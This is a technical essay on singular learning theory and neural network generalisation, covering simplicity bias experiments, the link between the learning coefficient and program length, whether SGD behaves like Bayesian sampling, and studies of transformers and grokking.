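Three of Skalse's former co-authors and a colleague ran the most direct test of this bias in *Deep neural networks have an inbuilt Occam's razor* (Mingard, Rees et al., 2025). They studied functions that assign 0 or 1 to each of the 128 possible strings of seven bits, of which there are 2¹²⁸, or about 3 × 10³⁸. No program can compute Kolmogorov complexity, so they instead measured how far a compression algorithm can shorten a function's list of 128 outputs. They drew the parameters of a tanh network with ten layers of 40 neurons from a Gaussian distribution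 100 million times and recorded which function each draw produced.

When the Gaussian had a standard deviation of 1, a function's probability fell with its complexity, C, about as fast as the number of functions rises (2^C). Simple and complex functions were therefore about equally likely overall. With a standard deviation of 8, the bias towards simple functions was weaker. The simplest functions were still about 10²⁵ times as probable as the average function, but complex functions were so numerous that random draws nearly always produced them. A slightly weaker bias is enough to cause this. If probability fell as 2^(−0.9C), functions of complexity 120 would be about 1,000 times as likely in total as functions of complexity 20.

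Mingard and colleagues then trained both networks to fit 64 of the 128 inputs perfectly and tested them on the other 64. About 2 × 10¹⁹ functions fit the training half, and a learner that picks among them uniformly does no better than chance. The network with the stronger bias made far fewer errors when the target function was simple. Its advantage shrank as the targets became more complex, and both networks did poorly on very complex targets. Mingard and colleagues also found that larger standard deviations increased test error on two image datasets, although those systems were too big for them to repeat the full Bayesian calculation.

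These results give reason to expect good predictions from simple functions only when the data are simple. No learner outperforms another when performance is averaged over all possible targets. Skalse acknowledges that the simplicity of real-world problems is an assumption that mathematics cannot prove.

In their experiment, Mingard and colleagues changed the width of the Gaussian distribution over parameters and kept the architecture fixed. Both Gaussians are positive everywhere, so the local RLCT at a given parameter is the same whichever is used as the prior. A large difference in generalisation can therefore arise without any change in the local RLCTs.

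The rival account has a gap of its own, as a commenter on Skalse's post showed. One way to describe a function is to describe the parameter-function map and then say which region of parameter space computes the function. Saying this takes about −log₂ P(f) bits, where P(f) is the region's share of the prior. The shortest description can't be longer than this one, so

P(f) ≤ 2^(−C(f) + c),

where c includes the length of the description of the map. Every map that is itself simple therefore gives complex functions low probability, and this includes the map from coefficients to polynomials. But the inequality is only an upper bound, and it does not guarantee any simple function a high probability. Mingard and colleagues measured that neural networks do give many simple functions a high probability, which is different from explaining why they do.

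Patrick Foré, a professor at the University of Amsterdam, thought the two accounts need not compete. Skalse's explanation is also a theory of how singular models learn, so one could count it as part of singular learning theory and ask how its quantities relate to the RLCT.

### Simplicity and program length

Murfet (2024), *Simple versus Short*, later gave a case in which the RLCT does not track program length. The parameters are programs for a universal computer, extended so that the computer may misread each symbol of the program with some small probability. The truth is the output of an error-free program, and K measures how far misreadings change the output. Murfet shows that if the program still gives the right answer when the computer misreads a certain symbol up to s times in one run, that symbol contributes at most 1/(s + 2) to λ. For example, a symbol can contribute 1/2 if a single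 misreading spoils the answer, but at most 1/3 if the program tolerates one misreading.

The posterior can therefore put more weight on a program that corrects errors than on an equally long and accurate one that doesn't. A program can correct errors by running a calculation several times and taking a majority vote, but this makes it slower, and few people would call it simpler. Murfet warns against assuming any basic link between the RLCT and description length until someone proves one. Nobody knows whether training neural networks favours error correction, though he suggests looking at "backup heads", components of transformers that take over when another component fails.

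Lucius Bushnaq, writing at the AI company Goodfire, came at the link from the other side in *From SLT to AIT* (2025), where AIT stands for algorithmic information theory, the study of program length. He bounds the total loss of a Bayesian learner, in bits, over any number n of yes-or-no labels. Choose any parameter w* and any tolerance ε. Then

total loss of the learner ≤ total loss of w* + nε + log₂(V/V_ε),

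where V is the volume of the whole uniform prior and V_ε is the volume of the parameters whose log-probabilities match those of w* to within ε on every possible input. The proof is short. The learner's total loss is minus the logarithm of the likelihood averaged over the prior. Dropping every parameter outside the matching set can only lower that average, and each parameter inside it has at least 2^(−nε) times the likelihood of w*.

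If the matching parameters fill 2^(−1000) of the prior, the last term is 1,000 bits, or 0.1 bit per label over 10,000 labels. The bound holds at any n and does not require the inputs to come from one fixed distribution, so it avoids Skalse's objection about infinite data. However, it requires parameters to match w* on every input the learner might meet, whereas the RLCT uses the average over the training distribution. The bound also holds for polynomials, so it does not explain what is special about networks.

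*From SLT to AIT* offers two conjectures connecting parameter volume with program length. The first is that Bayesian learning over programs with limited time and memory predicts nearly as well as any function in a network, with some extra loss for describing the network's architecture. Bushnaq expects something like this to be true. The second is that Bayesian learning with a network predicts nearly as well as any short program that runs within the same time and memory limits. This would support much of the claim in Carroll's title, because such programs would have to occupy large volumes of parameter space. Bushnaq thinks the second conjecture is false for arbitrary architectures and tried to prove it for transformers that write out intermediate steps.

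The attempt failed because of the unused parameters. A short program stored in a network's neurons leaves some neurons unused, and these must not affect the calculation, whatever values their parameters take. A strongly negative offset keeps a ReLU neuron's output at zero, so its other weights can vary freely, but the offset must then stay strongly negative. In Bushnaq's constructions, the number of bits needed to fix the parameters was therefore a multiple of the program's length, whereas under the conjecture it should be at most the length plus a constant. With a multiple of 2, the guaranteed share of parameter space for a 1,000-bit program would fall from about 2^(−1000) to 2^(−2000).

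## Whether the result carries over to networks trained by SGD

Hardly anyone trains a neural network by Bayesian updating. Stochastic gradient descent (SGD) starts from random parameters, estimates the slope of the loss on a small random batch of data, takes a step downhill and repeats. It ends at a single setting of the parameters, whereas a Bayesian learner ends with a distribution over all settings. In *DSLT 2. Why Neural Networks obey Occam's Razor*, Carroll concludes that neural networks can generalise well but adds "...sort of", because SGD may not find the regions that the posterior favours. He postulates that SGD and Bayesian updating are equivalent in some sense, and calls making this precise a key open problem.

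One reader objected that there was no proof "or even evidence" that SGD reaches points with a low RLCT. Carroll answered that either the posterior or an optimiser such as SGD, rather than the network itself, picks out parameters, and that Watanabe's theorem covers only the posterior. On SGD, he wrote that "we don't know yet".

Another reader pointed out that in the example with two wells, the posterior eventually moves to the well with the lower loss, but SGD would presumably never climb out of the other one. Carroll agreed that on the loss K(w) = (w + 1)²(w − 1)⁴, SGD stays in the nearest basin. He suspected that spaces with many dimensions behave differently, but could not say how.

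In this example, gradient descent and the posterior give very different odds for the flat well. K has a peak at w = −1/3, so gradient descent with small steps goes to −1 from any starting point left of the peak and to 1 from any point right of it. If the starting points are uniform between −2 and 2, about 58% of runs end in the flat well at 1. That gives odds of 1.4 to 1 at every n, while the posterior odds grow without limit as n increases. If the floor of the flat well were raised slightly, most runs would still end there, even when n is large enough that the well holds almost none of the posterior probability.

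### Noise that turns descent into sampling

Gradient descent becomes a Bayesian sampler if one adds the right noise. The Langevin equation describes a parameter that drifts downhill on a function U while random kicks push it about:

dw = −∇U(w) dt + √2 dB,

where B is Brownian motion. In the long run, under mild conditions, the parameter visits each region with probability density proportional to e^(−U). Choosing U = nL_n − log φ makes this density the posterior. Stochastic gradient Langevin dynamics (SGLD) approximates the equation with small steps, using gradients from random batches and adding Gaussian noise.

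Reaching the long-run behavior can take a very long time. In the two-well example, the peak has height 1.4, so at n = 10,000 the parameter has to climb about 14,000 units of U, and the typical wait to cross the peak is of order e^14,000. Even an ideal sampler would therefore stay in its first well for any practical length of time.

Ordinary SGD adds no Gaussian noise, but its random batches make the gradient noisy. *A Bayesian Perspective on Generalization and Stochastic Gradient Descent* (2017) shows that SGD would follow a Langevin equation if this noise had the same strength in every direction and at every parameter. Real batch noise varies with both direction and parameter. With squared error, for example, it vanishes at any parameter that fits every training example exactly, because each example's gradient is zero there. SGD stops at such a parameter, while a Langevin sampler would keep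 moving.

*Stochastic Gradient Descent as Approximate Bayesian Inference* (2017) shows that SGD with a constant step size approaches an optimum and then keeps moving around it. With suitable settings, the distribution of its positions around the optimum approximates the posterior. However, Hennick and De Baerdemacker point out in *Almost Bayesian* (2025) that this analysis assumes a quadratic minimum. That is the regular case, where singular learning theory adds nothing to the BIC.

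### Counting the functions that SGD finds

Carroll cited an experiment that compared functions instead of parameters as evidence for his postulate. Mingard, Valle-Pérez and colleagues defined a function as the list of labels that a network gives to a fixed set of test inputs, and estimated two probabilities for each function (*Is SGD a Bayesian sampler?*, 2020).

For SGD, they trained the same network 10,000 to 1,000,000 times, each time from new random parameters. They stopped each run once the network classified every training example correctly, and counted how often each list of labels appeared. The Bayesian probability is the chance that randomly drawn parameters produce the list, given that they fit the training data. They approximated it with a Gaussian process, a distribution over functions that exactly describes an infinitely wide random network. For squared error, they could sample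 from this process and count as before, but for cross-entropy, the usual loss for classification, they needed a second approximation.

The tasks were all two-class problems, using images of digits and clothing, film reviews, and measurements of the ionosphere. The two probabilities agreed closely for fully connected, convolutional and recurrent networks. Among functions that fit the training data, the Bayesian probability varied by hundreds of orders of magnitude, and SGD mostly found functions in the tiny group with the highest probability. Common variants of SGD such as Adam, which adapts the step size for each parameter, gave similar results. The optimiser and batch size had small but measurable effects, and changing the step size could offset a change in batch size.

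A million runs cannot measure a probability much below one in a million. Mingard and colleagues also compared only functions that SGD found or that both methods found, so the comparison would miss any function that the posterior favours but SGD never reaches. They mention another group's work that used Monte Carlo sampling to approximate finite-width Bayesian networks and found larger differences from SGD.

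A Gaussian process has no network parameters and therefore no RLCT, which is a further difficulty for Carroll's argument. The experiment supports the step from the posterior to SGD, but not the claim that λ determines what the posterior favours. The experimenters, who included Skalse, attributed good generalisation to the parameter-function map, as Skalse later did in his criticism of singular learning theory.

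### Late training as diffusion through a porous material

Hennick and De Baerdemacker bring λ into the dynamics. In open space, a diffusing particle travels a distance that grows like t^(1/2). They found that the parameters of a network late in training move more slowly, as water does in clay. In their model the low-loss parameters are the pores, and λ describes how the volume of the pores shrinks with the tolerance. A second number, the spectral dimension d_s, describes how quickly SGD spreads through that volume. The distance travelled grows like t^(d_s/2λ), and the diffusion coefficient measured at a length scale ξ is

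D = ξ^(2 − 2λ/d_s).

If SGD reaches a steady state in a region where D is constant, its density there is proportional to e^(−L_n/D), with one constant set to 1. The likelihood is e^(−nL_n), so raising the SGD density to the power nD and multiplying by the prior gives the posterior, up to normalisation. Statisticians call raising a density to a power "tempering". According to the model, SGD therefore samples from a tempered version of the local posterior.

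D is constant only where λ is constant, so the derivation applies only within a single region of constant λ. But Carroll's argument requires comparing regions with different values of λ.

Their experiment does compare groups of solutions. They trained a small ReLU network from 500 random starting points to separate the two interlocking crescents of points in "moons", a standard toy dataset, and discarded the runs that did not converge. They approximated the posterior with SGLD, sorted the solutions into clusters and compared how much probability SGD and SGLD gave to each cluster. SGD on its own gave one cluster too much probability. After tempering with ξ = 0.5, the KL divergence between the two distributions was only 0.009.

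This is weaker evidence than it looks from the number. Hennick and De Baerdemacker chose ξ by checking which values made the distributions agree, so the experiment does not test a prediction made in advance. They also started SGLD from the SGD solutions with the lowest loss and the lowest estimated λ, so their approximate posterior was unlikely to include a region that SGD had missed.

The interpretation also depends on ξ. They say the formula gives faster diffusion where λ is low. This is true when ξ is above 1, but at ξ = 0.5 diffusion is slower there. If λ rises from d_s to 2d_s, D rises from 1 to 4 at ξ = 0.5 but falls from 1 to 1/4 at ξ = 2.

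The theory also assumes large batches and small steps, and it does not cover Adam. In tests on handwritten digits, networks trained with Adam had a mean estimated λ of 3.1 and a test accuracy of 90.4%, compared with 12.5 and 94.1% for SGD. The estimates varied widely and the averages mix many settings, but a lower λ did not guarantee better predictions across optimisers.

### Drift along the set of perfect fits

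A large network usually has a continuum of parameters that fit its training data perfectly. Larsson (2026), in *Langevin dynamics along the zero set of real-analytic potentials*, asks how noise moves a parameter along such a set. He writes the training loss as V and studies

dX = −β∇V(X) dt + √2 dB

for very large β, starting from a point where V = 0. The strong pull downhill keeps the parameter close to the zero set, but the noise can still move it along the set.

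His example is V = x₁^(2k₁) x₂^(2k₂), which is zero on both coordinate axes. Take k₁ = 2 and k₂ = 1, so that V = x₁⁴x₂². Away from the origin, λ is 1/2 on the x₁-axis and 1/4 on the x₂-axis. A parameter on the x₁-axis sits in a valley whose walls rise like x₁⁴x₂², so the valley gets wider as x₁ approaches zero. Noise shakes the parameter from side to side much faster than it moves along the axis. Averaging over the shaking leaves a drift along the axis of

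−(k₁/k₂)/x₁ = −2/x₁.

The drift points towards the origin and becomes infinitely strong there. After reaching the origin, the parameter cannot go back along the x₁-axis and continues along the x₂-axis, where λ is lower. When k₁ = k₂, as in the loss a²b², the parameter stops at the origin, where λ is the same as on the axes but the multiplicity is higher.

For a general analytic loss, Larsson divides the zero set into parts according to λ and multiplicity and derives a candidate for the limiting motion on each part. The parameter moves within its part until it meets a more singular one. It can only reach parts connected to its starting point by a continuous path of perfect fits, and no such path joins the two wells in Carroll's example. If the perfect fits of a large network form a connected set, this would be one way many dimensions help.

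The result is not yet a theorem about SGD. Larsson assumes noise of equal strength in all directions, which suits SGLD better than SGD, and an analytic loss, which excludes ReLU networks. He has not proved that the full process converges to the candidate motion, or that the motions on different parts join into a single process. His λ also comes from the loss on a fixed training sample, whereas Watanabe's generalisation formula uses the expected loss. Two perfect fits to the sample can give different predictions on new data, so a drift towards a lower λ on the sample need not improve those predictions.

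### Estimating λ for a trained network

To test any of this on a real network, one has to measure λ near the parameter w* at which training ended. Papers on trained networks call this local RLCT the local learning coefficient. The usual estimator is

λ̂ = nβ (average of L_n(w) near w* − L_n(w*)),

where SGLD supplies the nearby parameters by sampling from a density proportional to

e^(−nβL_n(w) − (γ/2)|w − w*|²).

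The constant β, often set to 1/log n, softens the likelihood as in the WBIC, and γ keeps the samples near w*. With γ = 0, the average loss is 1/(2nβ) when the loss is w² and 1/(4nβ) when it is w⁴, which gives the correct values of λ̂, 1/2 and 1/4.

The choice of γ can distort the estimate. For the loss w² with γ = 2nβ, the estimator returns 1/4, so its regular minimum looks as singular as the minimum of w⁴. Estimates are therefore easiest to compare when they use the same settings.

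Nobody has proved that SGLD samples correctly in a neural network. Hitchcock and Hoogland (2025), in *From Global to Local*, explain that the usual guarantees require the gradient not to grow too fast, and that degenerate losses tend to violate this condition. For example, with the loss w⁴ and a step of 0.01 times the gradient, any parameter beyond about 7 overshoots zero and lands farther from it than it started.

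They therefore tested samplers on deep linear networks, which multiply their input by a sequence of matrices and for which λ is known exactly. Five samplers recovered useful information about λ in networks with up to about 100 million parameters, and a version of SGLD that rescales the step for each parameter did best. This supports using the estimator, but its accuracy in transformers is uncertain because the exact values aren't known.

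### A general solution that appears and then fades

Carroll, Jesse Hoogland, Matthew Farrugia-Roberts and Murfet later tested the accuracy-complexity tradeoff on transformers. They trained networks with 2.65 million parameters on sequences of 16 pairs (x, y). Every y in a sequence is t·x plus noise, where the task t is a list of eight numbers. The transformer has to work out t from the earlier pairs to predict the next y. For each run, they fixed a set of M tasks and drew each training sequence's task from it.

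There are two good ways to make the prediction. Ridge regression, a form of least squares that penalises large coefficients, works for any task. A more specialised method averages the M training tasks, giving more weight to those that fit the earlier pairs. It has a lower loss on the training tasks but does badly on other tasks.

With a few tasks, the transformers learned the specialised method directly. With 16 to 128 tasks, they moved towards ridge regression and then away from it, so their loss on new tasks fell and later rose. With 362 or more, they approached ridge regression and stayed close to it.

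The explanation treats training time as if it were sample size. *You Are What You Eat* (Pepin Lehalleur, Hoogland et al., 2025), a position paper that Carroll co-wrote, hypothesises that SGD at a given step favours the solutions that the posterior would favour at some sample size n, and that this n rises as training continues. It acknowledges that SGD does not necessarily find the most probable parameters. Under the hypothesis, a transformer should pass through ridge regression only if the specialised method has a lower loss and a higher λ than ridge. More tasks should raise the λ of the specialised method and reduce its advantage in loss.

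The estimates partly support this. The λ of the specialised transformers rose with M and passed the value for ridge regression at about the point where the temporary solution began to appear. It stopped rising above 32 tasks, which Carroll and colleagues had not expected. They suggest that those transformers may not have fully learned the specialised method. They estimated λ from fully trained transformers, so the value for ridge regression comes from runs with many tasks, not from the temporary solution itself. The temporary solution's λ may differ from that value because λ depends on the data distribution.

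The runs with 362 or more tasks are harder to explain, because these transformers never left ridge regression. The specialised method always has a slightly lower loss, so the posterior must eventually give it more probability. Carroll and colleagues list too little training, limited capacity and loss of the ability to keep learning as possible causes. They also allow that SGD may follow a different rule from the posterior.

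### Grokking and a falling λ

Some networks change in the opposite direction. In grokking, a network fits its training data early, predicts badly on new data for a long time, and then suddenly generalises. Training loss is already close to zero before the change, so a tradeoff in which lower loss offsets a higher λ cannot explain it.

Cullen, Estan-Ruiz and colleagues (2026), in *A Basin-Selection Perspective on Grokking via Singular Learning Theory*, studied small networks that learn addition modulo a prime. They distinguish which solution the posterior prefers from when SGD moves to it. The posterior stays the same throughout training because the dataset does, so it cannot explain the delay before SGD moves to the preferred solution.

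In 100 runs with p = 53 and 1,024 hidden neurons, the estimated λ, computed from the training data alone, rose to a peak and then fell as accuracy on unseen sums improved. An estimate of the average curvature followed λ until the network generalised, but then rose while λ continued to fall. The result fits the idea that SGD moves from a complex solution to a simpler one with similar training loss. The runs also used weight decay, which steadily shrinks the parameters, so the noise in SGD may not have caused the move.

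The paper's theory gives less support. For this network, its formulas put λ at no more than 27,136 for a solution that memorises and at 80,896 for a typical solution that generalises, which is the reverse of the expected order. The two figures describe different models, since the hidden layer is frozen in the first and every weight can vary in the second. Cullen and colleagues note that a trained network can fall below 80,896 if it uses fewer distinct neurons. It would have to use fewer than 344 of the 1,024 to fall below 27,136. The evidence that λ is lower after grokking therefore comes from the measured curve rather than the formulas.

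### Levine's opposing staircases

In September 2026, Levine still described it as a central open question whether gradient descent selects solutions as the posterior does. He proposes to start with deep linear networks, where mathematicians can solve the training dynamics exactly under suitable starting conditions. Such a network learns the separate components of its target one after another. With two layers, the learned strength a of a component with target strength s follows

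τ da/dt = 2a(s − a),

where τ sets the time scale. If τ = 0.5 and a starts at 0.001, a component with s = 1 is half learned at t = 1.7 and one with s = 0.5 at t = 3.1. The loss therefore falls like a staircase, with a plateau before each new component.

Levine asks whether complexity rises in steps that match the drops in loss. The first obstacle is that each plateau lies near a saddle, a point from which the loss rises in some directions and falls in others. Because some nearby parameters have a lower loss than the saddle, the volume that defines the usual λ does not shrink to zero as the tolerance does. As a possible replacement, he suggests counting the parameters whose loss is within ε of the saddle's, above or below.

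A small calculation, which is not Levine's, suggests that this replacement will not produce a staircase that climbs with each new component. The calculation uses a network with two weights, a target of 1 and the loss ½(1 − ab)². Near the saddle at a = b = 0, the loss differs from its value there by about ab, and the area where |ab| < ε is of order ε log(1/ε), so the exponent λ is 1. Near the curve of solutions, ab = 1, the loss grows quadratically with distance from the curve, so λ = 1/2. The exponent therefore falls as the network learns. In larger networks it cannot exceed 1 at any saddle, because the parameters with exactly the saddle's loss form a surface with only one dimension fewer than the whole space.
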